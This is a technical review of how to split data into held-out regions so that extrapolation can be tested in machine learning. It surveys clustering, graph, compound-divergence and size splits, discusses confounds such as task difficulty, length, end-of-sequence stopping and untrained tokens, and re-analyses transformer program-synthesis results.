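Biologists and chemists have worked for years on keeping a margin between training and test data, because their data contain many near-copies. Proteins with a common ancestor resemble each other, and drug developers often make long series of small changes to one molecule. Tools such as CD-HIT and MMseqs2 group similar protein sequences into clusters, and researchers put each whole cluster in either training or test. But Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refnd* that these tools use shortcuts to save time, so very similar sequences can end up in different clusters.

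Lavertu and colleagues instead connect two items with an edge whenever their distance is below a threshold τ. Items joined by a chain of edges form a connected component, and each component again goes entirely to training or entirely to test. Two items closer than τ always belong to the same component, so every test item is at least τ from every training item.

At x = 3, the nineteen expressions from earlier have values from −0.28 to 27. With τ = 2 they form seven components, and a researcher could hold out the one at 9, which contains x² and 3x. The method fails with τ = 4, because a single component then contains fifteen of the expressions. Its lowest and highest values are more than 12 apart, but a chain of small steps connects them.

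In dense datasets, one component can contain nearly every item. Lavertu and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm to divide large components into tightly connected communities, then remove every training item that still has an edge to a test item. This restores the margin between the two sets but discards some training data. An enumerated universe of programs is likely to be dense, since most programs have many close variants. The same filter could also add a margin to a radius split, which otherwise has none.

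Computing the graph exactly means comparing every pair, and seven million programs form about 24 trillion pairs. Lavertu and colleagues use an approximate search whose running time grows much more slowly, but it can miss edges, and each missed edge may put a close pair on opposite sides of the split. They tested their splits on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop their growth. Models that predict potency scored lower on these splits than on random or MMseqs2 splits. The lower scores are consistent with leakage in the other splits, but a lower score alone does not prove that a split is more realistic.

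### Minimising total similarity

In *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) define leakage as the sum of the similarities between all pairs of items on different sides of the split. They prove that finding the split with the least leakage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. DataSAIL therefore groups the items into a fixed number of clusters and uses an optimisation program to distribute the clusters between the sides. If each data point is a pair, such as a drug and a protein, the method may put the drug in training and the protein in test, in which case it must discard the pair.

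A split with a low total similarity between training and test items can still contain near-copies. Suppose one split has a single training-test pair with similarity 1 and 99 pairs with similarity 0.1, for a total of 10.9. Another has 100 pairs with similarity 0.2, for a total of 20. The first scores better on DataSAIL's measure, even though one of its test items may have an exact copy in training. In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) contrast their approach with setting a maximum similarity between training and test items. Researchers need such a maximum to claim that a structure was absent from training.

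The *Addendum* also scores the splits that come with well-known datasets. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) explains that many chemists use a scaffold split, which groups molecules by their structural framework. In MoleculeNet, a standard collection of molecular datasets, the scaffold splits of three datasets had leakage scores between 0.331 and 0.337, while the random splits of other datasets scored between 0.307 and 0.351. A new framework can therefore be a weak form of novelty, because two different frameworks may still closely resemble each other. DataSAIL's own splits scored lower on all the MoleculeNet datasets, but the comparison favours DataSAIL because it minimises the quantity that the score measures. PINDER, a split purpose-built for protein interactions, still scored lower than DataSAIL's split, at 0.007 against 0.014.

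Splitting by labels instead of content can leak a lot of training data into the test set. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) examines five samples of about 50,000 protein interactions each. When the split only prevented the same interaction from appearing twice, 86% of the test interactions had leaked from training. Keeping all interactions from one database entry on the same side lowered this to 65%. Different entries often describe nearly the same proteins, just as different expression trees can describe the same function.

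### Holding out cells of a grid

If a fixed set of factors describes every item, researchers can hold out chosen combinations of factor values. Camposampiero and colleagues select a range of values on each factor and a number c, then hold out every item with more than c factors in the selected ranges. For example, three factors with four values each make 64 combinations. If the selected range on each factor contains two values, the rule holds out 32 combinations when c = 1 and 8 when c = 2.

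| c | Rule for holding out a cell | Cells held out | Are all single values in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all three factors in the selected range | 8 | yes |
| 1 | at least two factors in the selected range | 32 | yes |
| 0 | at least one factor in the selected range | 56 | no |

A smaller c makes the test items less like the training items, but it also leaves less to train on. To separate these effects, Camposampiero and colleagues adjusted the ranges to keep the amount and variety of training data the same.

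Where the selected values lie on each axis can also matter. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, trained pairs of networks to communicate about a heart shape that varied in horizontal position, vertical position and orientation, with eight values for each. They selected four values on each axis and held out the 256 of 512 combinations that contained at least two selected values. In one version the selected values alternated with the others, and in another they were the first four on each axis. This choice significantly affected test results when the networks saw images, but not when they received symbolic codes. A likely reason is that the codes gave each value its own slot, so the values had no order and the two versions differed only in their labels.

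Programs don't fit easily into such a grid, because a tree with six operators has more parts than a tree with two. A researcher can define yes-or-no factors such as "contains sin" and "contains ×" and hold out programs that have both, as in the earlier example. This keeps the combination out of the training data, but it ignores where in the tree the two operators occur.

### Maximising compound divergence

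In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a method for splitting structures of varying size. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions, each with a matching database query. They generated the questions from 443 rules, so the rules behind each question are known. These rules are the atoms, and groups of connected rule applications are the compounds.

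A good split, in their view, has similar atoms on both sides and very different compounds. They measure both with the formula

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

where p is an item's share in training, q is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if nothing is shared. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

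The small α makes the divergence sensitive to whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose the test set contains only one compound, which makes up 1% of training. The divergence is 0.90 with α = 0.5 but only 0.37 with α = 0.1. If the compound were absent from training, the divergence would be 1 in both cases. A small α therefore suits the study of support, because the model has still seen a compound that is rare in training.

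To build a split, Keysers and colleagues start with two empty sets and add one example at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences close to their targets. They sometimes remove examples when they get stuck. Their maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits of CFQ have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of 0.02.

They also measured simpler splits in the same way. When they held out whole query patterns, training and test shared no patterns, but the compound divergence was only 0.008 because the compounds on the two sides were almost the same. Reporting only that the patterns were disjoint would make the test sound much harder than it was.

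MCD splits have the opposite weakness, because they push the training and test distributions apart without making their supports disjoint. In CFQ, 2% to 8% of the test queries' patterns still occurred in training. In SCAN, a smaller dataset of navigation commands, the figure was 26% to 32%. CFQ's training queries were also shorter, averaging 73% to 84% of the length of its test queries.

Most datasets do not record the rules that generated them, so *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method by taking atoms and compounds from the target query. In a geography question, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Every atom must appear in training at least once, and the algorithm then swaps examples between the training and held-out sets to raise the compound divergence. The same approach would work for arithmetic programs,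 with operators as atoms and small subtrees as compounds.

### Holding out whole problems

In planning, a domain sets the possible actions, while a problem sets the objects, the starting state and the goal. Stacking blocks with a robot arm is a domain, and one particular set of blocks to rearrange is a problem. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict the state that follows an action, using text embeddings from a language model. Their data contain nearly three million transitions, but these come from only 67 problems and nine domains.

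A random split of the transitions puts transitions from every problem in both the training and held-out sets. The same transition can even appear in both if it occurs in several plans. On this split, the network ranked the correct next state among its top five of 128 candidates 99.7% of the time. This fell to 54.6% with whole problems held out and to 6.6% with whole domains held out, close to the 3.9% expected by chance.

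Part of the first drop comes from how the wrong candidates were chosen. In the random split, they came from the whole domain, and in three domains a method that simply predicted "no change" scored 73.7%. In the test on new problems, they came from the same problem as the right candidate, which makes them harder to tell apart from it. Comparing the splits still shows how much of a high score depends on having seen the same problems. With so few problems and domains, the result for new ones also depends heavily on which ones the researchers hold out.

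### Holding out sizes

Size is the easiest property to split on because it needs no embedding. In *How Far Can You Grow?*, Polat, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) split nanoparticles by size. They cut spheres with radii from 6 to 30 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) out of ten kinds of crystal, and models have to generate the atoms' positions. The training radii lie between 8 and 28 ångströms, and the extrapolation test uses 6, 7, 29 and 30.

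Their interpolation test is better designed than most. Its radii of 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21 ångströms also never occur in training, but they lie between training radii. Both tests are therefore support-disjoint from training, and only the extrapolation test leaves the convex hull of the training sizes, so comparing them isolates the effect of leaving the training range.

The number of atoms in a particle grows with the cube of its radius, so a small change in radius can greatly change the number of atoms. The largest test particle has 11,298 atoms, 24% more than the largest in training, and the smallest has 33 atoms, 59% fewer than the smallest in training. Polat and colleagues also rotate the particles and keep test orientations at least 8 degrees from training orientations in the interpolation test and at least 10 degrees in the extrapolation test, so the two tests differ slightly in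 orientation as well as size. All ten crystals appear in training, so the split doesn't test extrapolation to new materials.

Splitting programs or sentences by size usually changes more than size. When Keysers and colleagues trained on CFQ's shorter queries and tested on its longer ones, the atom divergence was 0.033, compared with 0.000 for a random split and above the 0.02 limit they set for their own splits, because longer queries use some rules more often than shorter ones do. A size split guarantees that the model has never produced an output of the tested size, but it cannot show whether a failure comes from the length itself or from something that changes with it.

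### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radius around a median | No test vector lies within the training radius | No margin at the boundary, and every pattern may still occur in training |
| Whole clusters | No cluster is on both sides | Near-copies can sit in different clusters |
| Connected components of a similarity graph | Every test item is at least τ from all training items, if the graph is complete | One component may contain most of the data |
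| Minimum total similarity | None for individual pairs; the method seeks a low total | Single near-copies can remain |
| Molecular scaffolds | No structural framework is on both sides | Different frameworks can be very similar |
| Cells of a factor grid | The chosen combinations are absent from training; for c ≥ 1, each single value is present | Needs known factors and a fixed number of them |
| Maximum compound divergence | Atoms are similarly frequent on both sides, while compounds differ strongly | Some compounds and patterns remain shared, and test items tend to be longer |
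| Whole planning problems | No problem is on both sides | Datasets may contain few problems, and the domain's rules stay the same |
| Size | No test size lies within the training range | Other properties change along with size |

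## What besides novelty can cause a gap between the two regions?

In Voigt and colleagues' syntactic split, pass@1 was 5.8 points lower outside the boundary than inside it. The programs outside were less familiar to the model, but they may also have been longer or harder to write, and either would lower the score. Other flaws in a test make a model that cannot extrapolate look as if it can.

### A region that is harder in itself

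Some tasks are hard even for a model that has trained on many like them. If the held-out region contains more of these, the score drops there even if novelty has no effect. A larger share of easy tasks in that region can instead offset a large drop caused by novelty, leaving the two scores equal.

To check whether the new region is too hard for the architecture, researchers can train another model on both regions and give it the same test. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) report such a comparison in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. Their transformers read up to 40 points on a curve and predict the curve's height at one more value of x. For straight lines, y = ax + b, they drew x, a and b from −1 to 1 in training. When they drew a and b from −5 to 5 in the test, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 4.29. An otherwise identical model trained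 on the range −5 to 5 had an error of 0.03 on the same test, so the wider range is not too hard for this architecture.

The same control can also show that novelty is not the cause of a gap. A model trained on the range −100 to 100 had errors above 2,000 on tests well inside that range. If a model trained on a narrower range also did badly on those tests, its failure would be weak evidence about extrapolation.

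Statistical methods can sometimes separate difficulty from novelty without a second model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a rise in error into three parts: a larger share of hard examples that were common in training, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. In a support-disjoint split, no test item appears in training, so this method has no shared examples for measuring difficulty. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) explicitly assumes overlapping supports. A researcher with disjoint regions therefore has to train the second model.

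### Larger numbers

If a model is always off by 10%, its squared error grows a hundredfold when the correct answers become ten times larger. Naim and colleagues therefore also divided the error by the average squared answer, which gives a model that always answers zero a score of 1. This normalised error still rose from 0.00002 on the training range to 0.65 when a and b ranged from −10 to 10, so the larger size of the answers alone does not explain the failure.

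Large numbers might still reduce accuracy by themselves, for example by producing internal values that never occurred in training. To rule this out, Naim and colleagues trained a model on x between 0 and 1 and tested it on x between −1 and 0. Inputs in both regions have the same range of magnitudes, yet accuracy fell sharply once x became negative.

If a and b are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in the main experiments, this design also rules out differences in answer distribution and difficulty as causes of a gap. Changing the sign of both x and a leaves ax + b unchanged, so it turns every test prompt into a possible training prompt with the same answers. The two regions therefore have the same distribution of answers, are equally hard to learn, and differ only in the sign of x.

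Some controls damage the model they are meant to test. Naim and colleagues tried dividing the heights in each prompt by their typical size and scaling the prediction back up afterwards. This helped when a and b were far outside the training range, but it raised the error within the training range from 0.000009 to 0.10. A gap can shrink because the interpolation score got worse, so a smaller gap alone is not evidence of better extrapolation.

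### Longer outputs and the decision to stop

Longer answers offer more chances for error. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it gets 82% of ten-token answers and 67% of twenty-token answers entirely right. This is a relative drop of 18%, even if novelty has no effect.

Length can also cause total failure. Most models learn to end an answer with an end-of-sequence token. If no training answer has more than 22 tokens, the model may learn to stop by then even when the task requires a longer answer. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* using SCAN, the dataset of navigation commands. They trained transformers on short action sequences and tested them on longer ones, blocking the end token and cutting each output at the correct length so that only the content counted. They also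 trained models without an end token. The table gives the median accuracy of five runs.

| Length cutoff for training outputs | Normal model | Same model, end token blocked | Trained without an end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 36 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With a cutoff of 36, the normal model could produce the content of every test answer but scored zero, only because it stopped in the wrong place. The score with the end token blocked measures only content, because the researchers supply the length, which a user would not know. Training without the end token brought no consistent benefit in a German-to-English translation task.

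The cutoff of 22 has another confound. About 80% of its test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never occurs in training. The errors that remain after Newman and colleagues correct for stopping may come from this missing pattern instead of length.

Position can also cause a gap, because many transformers learn a separate vector for each place in a sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training example stay at their random starting values. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) examines this problem in COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences have at most two nested clauses or phrases of the kind tested, while the test sentences have three to twelve, and most published models scored close to zero on them. But the deeper sentences are also longer, and the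 variables in the formulas are numbered by word position, so the test formulas contain numbers that never appeared in training.

Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which added longer sequences and higher variable numbers without any deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples added, their small transformers beat the best published results on these tests. Much of the apparent inability to handle depth was a problem with length and numbering.

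### Tokens that never occur in training

A split can hold out a symbol by accident. If a researcher removes every expression that contains sin from the nineteen-expression universe, the model may fail to write sin x because it never saw the token sin in training, rather than because the structure is new. Removing only the expressions that combine sin with × avoids this problem, because both tokens still occur separately.

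*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) explains why untrained tokens cause so much trouble. A transformer stores a vector for each token, called an embedding. (Earlier, "embedding" meant a map of programs.) Many models use the same vector both to read the token and to score it as a possible output. A token absent from the data is never the right answer, so each training step pushes its vector away from whatever the network has just computed. Each step pushes all the absent tokens in the same direction, so they end up with nearly the same vector.

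They prove a version of this for ordinary gradient descent. At each step, the distance between the vectors of two absent tokens changes by a factor of at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, r is the greatest possible length of the network's final internal vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token. As the model learns never to output these tokens, p approaches zero and the factor drops below one. The proof does not cover AdamW, the optimiser in their experiments, but the vectors also became strongly alike there, even when λ was zero.

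The experiments used small logic problems of the form "if A then B; A is true; is B true?". The models trained on 150 to 9,600 different symbols, and the test replaced some or all of these with tokens that had not appeared in training. Standard transformers failed with even one new symbol. Adding a mechanism for copying tokens from the input and training on a large set of symbols solved the problem for one new symbol, but not when all the symbols were new. When Lazić and colleagues froze the token vectors at their random starting values, which kept them distinct, the models could also reason with entirely new symbols, so the earlier failures came from the token vectors rather than from a failure to learn the logic.

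Released models have the same weakness to some degree. Google's Gemma 3 models include 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens (1 means the same direction). In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smaller model further on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

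Checking that every token in the held-out region also occurs in training removes the worst of this problem, but the notation can still affect accuracy. COGS wrote each variable as "x", an underscore and a number. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore, which carry no meaning, their transformer's accuracy on names that had appeared only as subjects in training rose from 74% to 92%.

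### Equivalent programs and familiar answers

If the boundary is syntactic, equivalent programs can fall on opposite sides of it. A model can then raise its extrapolation score by copying an equivalent program from training, which can hide a failure to extrapolate. A behavioural boundary keeps equivalent programs on the same side, but a random draw inside it can still put one in training and another in the interpolation test. Copying then raises only the interpolation score, which exaggerates the gap.

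A researcher can prevent both errors by keeping each group of equivalent programs in one set. If the boundary is syntactic, this means discarding the groups that have members on both sides.

Even without such a copy in training, a model may find a correct answer with a familiar structure. Voigt and colleagues suggest that their model scored equally on both sides of the behavioural boundary because it used known syntax to match new behaviours. If so, the result is evidence of extrapolation to new behaviours but not to new structures.

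A grader that is too strict causes the opposite error. COGS gave credit only for the exact reference formula, including the variable numbers, even though renumbering the variables consistently doesn't change the meaning. Wu and colleagues replaced this grader with one that accepts consistent renumbering and ignores the order of the conditions.

### Questions that the training data leave open

A test is unfair if the training data support more than one rule and the grader accepts only one of them. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, found such a case in ReaSCAN, a dataset in which a model reads a command and steers an agent across a grid of coloured shapes. A typical training command tells the agent to walk to the square that is in the same row as the circle and in the same column as the box. One test replaces "and" with a second "that is", so the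 last condition applies to the circle instead of the square. But no training command contains a second "that is", and in the training commands both "and" and "that is" attach a condition to the square, so a model cannot learn from the data that the two differ.

Sikarwar and colleagues' model scored 27.3% on this test. When they changed the second "that is" back to "and", its predictions stayed the same 93% of the time. The model had applied a consistent rule that fitted the training data. After they added commands with a second "that is" to the training set, a transformer scored 85.6% on commands with a third. The two scores come from different commands, but the second suggests that the first was not due to an inability to handle nested conditions.

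Their other control gave the model part of the answer by including the number of the target's grid cell in the command. Accuracy was then 99.9% on every test. The model could steer the agent, so the errors came from identifying the target.

COGS has a similar problem. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only the objects of sentences, and one test uses them in subjects. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner could reasonably conclude that subjects cannot have such phrases. Their transformer scored zero at first. It reached 19% after they moved the object to the front of some training sentences, which put the phrases in new positions. It reached 83% when some subjects in training had another kind of modifier, which the formula marks with the same token as the held-out kind. This last change also makes the test less novel, so it is not a pure control.

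Researchers can write down the simplest rules that fit the training data and check whether those rules give the same answers on the test items. If they don't, the researchers should grade the model's answers under each rule. Such disagreement is less of a problem in tasks that ask for a program from input-output pairs, because the pairs show what the program must do.

### Random seeds, checkpoints and low scores

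Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can extrapolate very differently even if they interpolate equally well. In one of the COGS experiments, 20 transformers averaged 24.7% on the held-out phrases, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.8% to 37.6%. This implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 points across runs, so a single run would have been almost worthless as evidence. Voigt and colleagues averaged five runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points on the two sides of the syntactic boundary, so variation between runs does not explain their gap of 5.8 points. Repeated runs cannot show how much a result depends on where the boundary is, so a careful study would also vary the radius.

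The gap can also depend on when training stops. Lazić and colleagues trained models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 training symbols. Early in training, all three could copy a new symbol, but only the one with 9,600 kept this ability. Choosing the checkpoint with the best extrapolation score would therefore give three successes, while using the final checkpoint would give one. But choosing by extrapolation score uses information from the test region, which the model is supposed never to have seen. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of COGS results, one model scored 25% and 35% on two tests of deeper nesting, where no other published model scored above 12%, but its developers had tuned it on samples from the held-out region.

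Stopping as soon as the interpolation score levels off is also risky, because extrapolation may still be improving. Wu and colleagues therefore trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. Another solution is to choose the checkpoint using a third region, separate from both training and test.

Low scores make gaps hard to interpret. The syntactic gap in the program study is 5.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 30%. With ten samples per problem, the scores rise to 41.6% and 30.5%. The absolute gap nearly doubles, to 11.1 points, while the relative gap shrinks to about 27%, so sampling appears to widen the gap by one measure and narrow it by the other. The problem gets worse as scores approach zero. A fall from 2% to 1% is a relative drop of half, but on a test of 1,000 items it means solving 10 problems instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. If both scores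 are zero, there is no gap even though the model has not extrapolated. Researchers should report both scores and the absolute gap whenever they give a relative one.

### A design that separates novelty from the other causes

The controls fit together in one experiment with three models, which train on the inside region, the outside region and the whole space. Each takes both tests. If I and W are the scores of the models trained inside and on the whole space, then

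cost of novelty = (W outside − I outside) − (W inside − I inside).

The first bracket compares two models on the same outside tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks cancels out. The second bracket removes any general advantage the whole-space model has, such as one from a larger training set. Testing the model trained outside on the inside tasks shows whether performance drops as much in the other direction.

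The regions also need similar densities. In the universe of Voigt and colleagues, about 5.6 million programs lie inside the boundary and 1.4 million outside. A million training programs would be 18% of the inside region but 71% of the outside region, so a model trained outside would have seen programs much more similar to its test programs. A researcher could keep a random 1.4 million of the inside programs, draw 250,000 training programs from each region, and give the whole-space model both sets. The researcher can then check whether the densities match by comparing nearest-neighbour distances. Program lengths should match too. Each outside test program needs an inside partner with the same number of tokens, and the researcher should drop programs without a partner. Training programs in both regions should cover the same lengths.

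A simple baseline can detect leaks by submitting, for each test task, the training program whose outputs fit best. If the split keeps every group of equivalent programs on one side, this baseline must score zero, so any higher score means that some test programs are equivalent to training programs. A stronger version also tries every program that differs from the best-fitting one by a single operator. If this version does nearly as well as the transformer, the test programs are only small variations on the training programs.

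The last step is to check where the correct outputs fall. Sato and Sato show that the result depends on the definition of a structure. In an experiment with 1.5 million training expressions, fewer than 12% of the outputs were new if the positions of constants counted as part of the structure, and fewer than 6% if they did not. The check should therefore use the same definition as the split.

With five seeds for each of the three models, this design takes 15 training runs per split. That is feasible for small models, since Voigt and colleagues' runs took between 2 and 24 hours on one GPU.

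### An example with invented numbers

The table shows made-up pass@1 scores for two splits, A and B, of the same universe. Suppose the researcher has already matched lengths and densities.

| Invented scores | A, inside | A, outside | B, inside | B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained inside | 40% | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| Model trained outside | 38% | 24% | 14% | 47% |
| Model trained on the whole space | 41% | 24% | 31% | 48% |
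| Best-fitting program from the inside training set | 0% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| Tasks that the inside model solves with a new structure | – | 21% | – | 4% |

Researchers who trained only the first model would report a large failure on split A, where its score falls by 18 points, and perfect extrapolation on split B, where the score does not fall.

The other models' scores support the opposite conclusion. On split A, the model trained on the whole space also does much worse outside, so those tasks are harder even when they aren't novel. The loss due to novelty is (24 − 22) − (41 − 40), or 1 point, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test items. On split B, the outside tasks are easier, and the loss due to novelty is (48 − 30) − (31 − 30), or 17 points. The model trained outside shows the same pattern. On the inside tasks, it scores nearly as high as the whole-space model on split A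 but less than half as high on split B.

The last two rows show how the inside model reached 30% on split B. Copying a training program solves 12% of the outside tasks, so some training programs have equivalents outside the training region. The model solves only 4% of the tasks with a structure from outside its training region, compared with 21% on split A.

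## How well do transformers write programs and formulas from a held-out region?

Voigt and colleagues trained only one of the three models in this design, the one that sees the inside region. Their experiment still gives scores for programs from a known held-out region, and details from their supplement partly make up for the missing controls. Two studies of transformers that write formulas add evidence on how often the outputs are new and on what happens when a familiar formula is paired with unfamiliar data.

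### The task and the models

A small network turns each of a task's 1,000 input-output pairs into a vector. The transformer reads these vectors and writes the program one symbol at a time, without intermediate reasoning. The largest model has eight layers and vectors of 384 numbers, so it has roughly 14 million parameters if its layers have the usual proportions. Training ended when the loss on 1,000 separate programs stopped falling.

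Before the pairs reach the network, the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, which may lower every score. It maps 3 to 0.995 and 5 to 0.9999, and in 32-bit arithmetic everything above about 9 becomes exactly 1. Voigt and colleagues mention no rescaling before this step. Without rescaling, the network cannot distinguish an output of 20 from one of 2,000, and it has to identify a fast-growing function from the few inputs where its values are still small.

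### Scores on the two sides of the boundary

The table shows average scores over five training runs, with 1,000 programs in each test.

| Split | Samples per task | Interpolation test | Extrapolation test | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% | −5.8 points | −30% |
| Syntactic | 5 | 36.0% | 25.9% | −10.1 points | −28% |
| Syntactic | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% | −11.1 points | −27% |
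| Behavioural | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0.0 points | 0% |
| Behavioural | 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% | +1.0 points | +3% |
| Behavioural | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% | +0.7 points | +2% |

Scores fell outside the syntactic boundary but not outside the behavioural one. Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers struggle to write new syntax.

However, the two interpolation scores also differ by 5.7 points with one sample. The models scored 18.8% inside the syntactic boundary and 13.1% inside the behavioural one. This difference is almost as large as the syntactic gap, but leaving the training region cannot explain it, because each model was tested in the region it had trained on. The two regions must contain different mixes of tasks, and a different mix outside the syntactic boundary might also explain part of the drop there.

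The low score inside the behavioural boundary fits the earlier derivation, in which some of the strangest functions end up near the centre of that embedding. If so, the tasks outside the boundary may be easier, and the scores could be equal even though novelty lowers performance, as in the invented split B.

### More samples and larger models

We can also use the table to bound how many samples the model would need to close the syntactic gap. On average over the tasks, each additional sample raises pass@k by no more than the one before it. The outside score rises from 13.0% with one sample to 25.9% with five, so it must reach the inside score for one sample, 18.8%, by the third sample. Matching the inside score for five samples, 36.0%, would take at least 16 samples, because the outside score gains only 0.9 points per sample between five and ten samples and can't gain faster after that.

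Sampling helps considerably outside the boundary, where drawing ten samples more than doubles the number of solved tasks. Voigt and colleagues call sampling "highly inefficient" at discovering unseen structures, which is a fair description of the increasing computation it requires.

They also varied the size of the model from two to eight layers. Each doubling of computation added about the same number of points to the scores. The interpolation and extrapolation scores rose together in the behavioural split. In the syntactic split, the absolute gap between them widened, though, as with sampling, the relative gap may not have widened. Nothing in these results suggests that a larger model would close the gap, but the models tested were all tiny by commercial standards.

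### Which programs the model trains on

In their density experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained one model on each of the three samples described earlier, with a million programs per sample, and tested each model on all three kinds of data. "Diverse" data give each function equal weight, while "semantic" and "syntactic" data overrepresent programs from sparse areas of the behavioural and syntactic embeddings. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with 1, 5 and 10 samples.

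| Training data | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 / 39.8 / 47.1 | 18.9 / 37.8 / 44.5 | 19.5 / 41.1 / 49.0 |
| Semantic | 9.9 / 23.0 / 29.4 | 30.5 / 50.1 / 54.9 | 10.6 / 23.7 / 29.7 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 / 34.4 / 41.5 | 13.2 / 29.1 / 35.7 | 18.4 / 39.8 / 48.0 |

Scores in the same column come from the same tasks, so they can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. On the diverse test, the model trained on semantic data scored 9.9% with one sample, and the model trained on diverse data scored 19.3%. Training on semantic instead of diverse data therefore lowered the score by 9.4 points, more than the 5.8 points lost at the syntactic boundary. If the sampling formula excluded every function with six or more written forms, as it does when read literally, part of this loss comes from a support shift. Otherwise, all of it comes from a density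 shift, and a model can lose more from seeing one kind of program too rarely than another model loses from never seeing a kind at all.

Models trained on the diverse data scored nearly the same on all three tests. On the syntactic test, they did slightly better than models trained on the syntactic data. Models trained on the semantic data got the highest single score, 30.5%, but only on programs from the same distribution as their training data.

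### Is the outer region harder in itself?

Voigt and colleagues did not report how a model trained on the whole universe scores on programs outside the syntactic boundary, which would answer this question directly. The density experiment offers indirect evidence. Its syntactic test overrepresents programs from sparse areas, and the plots show that it reaches further toward the edges of the embedding. The model trained on diverse data scored 19.5% on this test and 19.3% on the diverse test, so unusual syntax does not seem to make a task harder for a model that has trained on all kinds of programs.

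This makes it more likely that novelty causes much of the syntactic gap. But the syntactic test also contains many programs from inside the boundary, and the difference between the two interpolation scores shows how much the mix of tasks matters. A comparison with the whole-space model from the earlier design would test the explanation directly.

Voigt and colleagues did not match the lengths of the inside and outside programs either. They did find that the model solved roughly the same share of tasks whatever the number of operators, so a difference in that number is unlikely to explain the gap. However, programs with the same number of operators can differ in how many symbols the model has to write. A program with six functions such as sin has 7 symbols, while one with six arithmetic operations has 13.

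Voigt and colleagues also do not report how many correct answers lay outside the boundary. Equivalent programs count as correct, so the 13.0% may be higher than the share of tasks the model solved with new syntax.

### A rerun with one program per function

In the supplementary experiment, which keeps only the shortest program for each function, copying a training program can never solve a task.

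| Split | Samples per task | Interpolation test | Extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Syntactic | 5 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Syntactic | 10 | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Behavioural | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Behavioural | 5 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Behavioural | 10 | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The relative gap in the syntactic split grew to about 56%. With one sample, the model solved about two tasks in a thousand outside the training region and four inside it, which would be weak evidence by itself. With ten samples, it solved about 16 tasks outside and 37 inside, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The behavioural split again showed no drop, but its scores are too low to support much of a conclusion.

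Pass@1 fell overall by much more than either gap. Inside the syntactic boundary, it was 18.8% in the main experiment and 0.4% in the rerun. Voigt and colleagues attribute this to the loss of alternative ways to write each function, which they call a crutch for the model. But the rerun also had 100,000 training programs instead of a million, and its test functions were probably harder. In the main universe, a simple function such as x has many written forms, including (x + x) − x and x + (x − x), and each form can become a separate test task that the answer "x" solves. In the rerun, x appears only once. The results cannot separate these three causes.

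Although its scores are low, the rerun is the study's clearest evidence that the model can write new programs, since every correct answer is a program that was not in the training set. Some of these answers may still lie inside the syntactic boundary, because a held-out function can also be written as a program there.

### Distance from the nearest training program

Voigt and colleagues also compared solved and failed tasks by their distance from the nearest training program. When they tested models outside the models' own training distribution, solved tasks were closer on average than failed ones. On the diverse test, where all distances were small, solved and failed tasks hardly differed in distance.

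In the main experiment, copying could produce this pattern, because a test program with an equivalent in the training data has a behavioural distance of zero. But the pattern also appeared in the rerun, where no test program had an equivalent in training. Either similar training programs help the model, or programs with close neighbours are easier for some other reason. The comparison does not control for difficulty, so it cannot rule out the second explanation.

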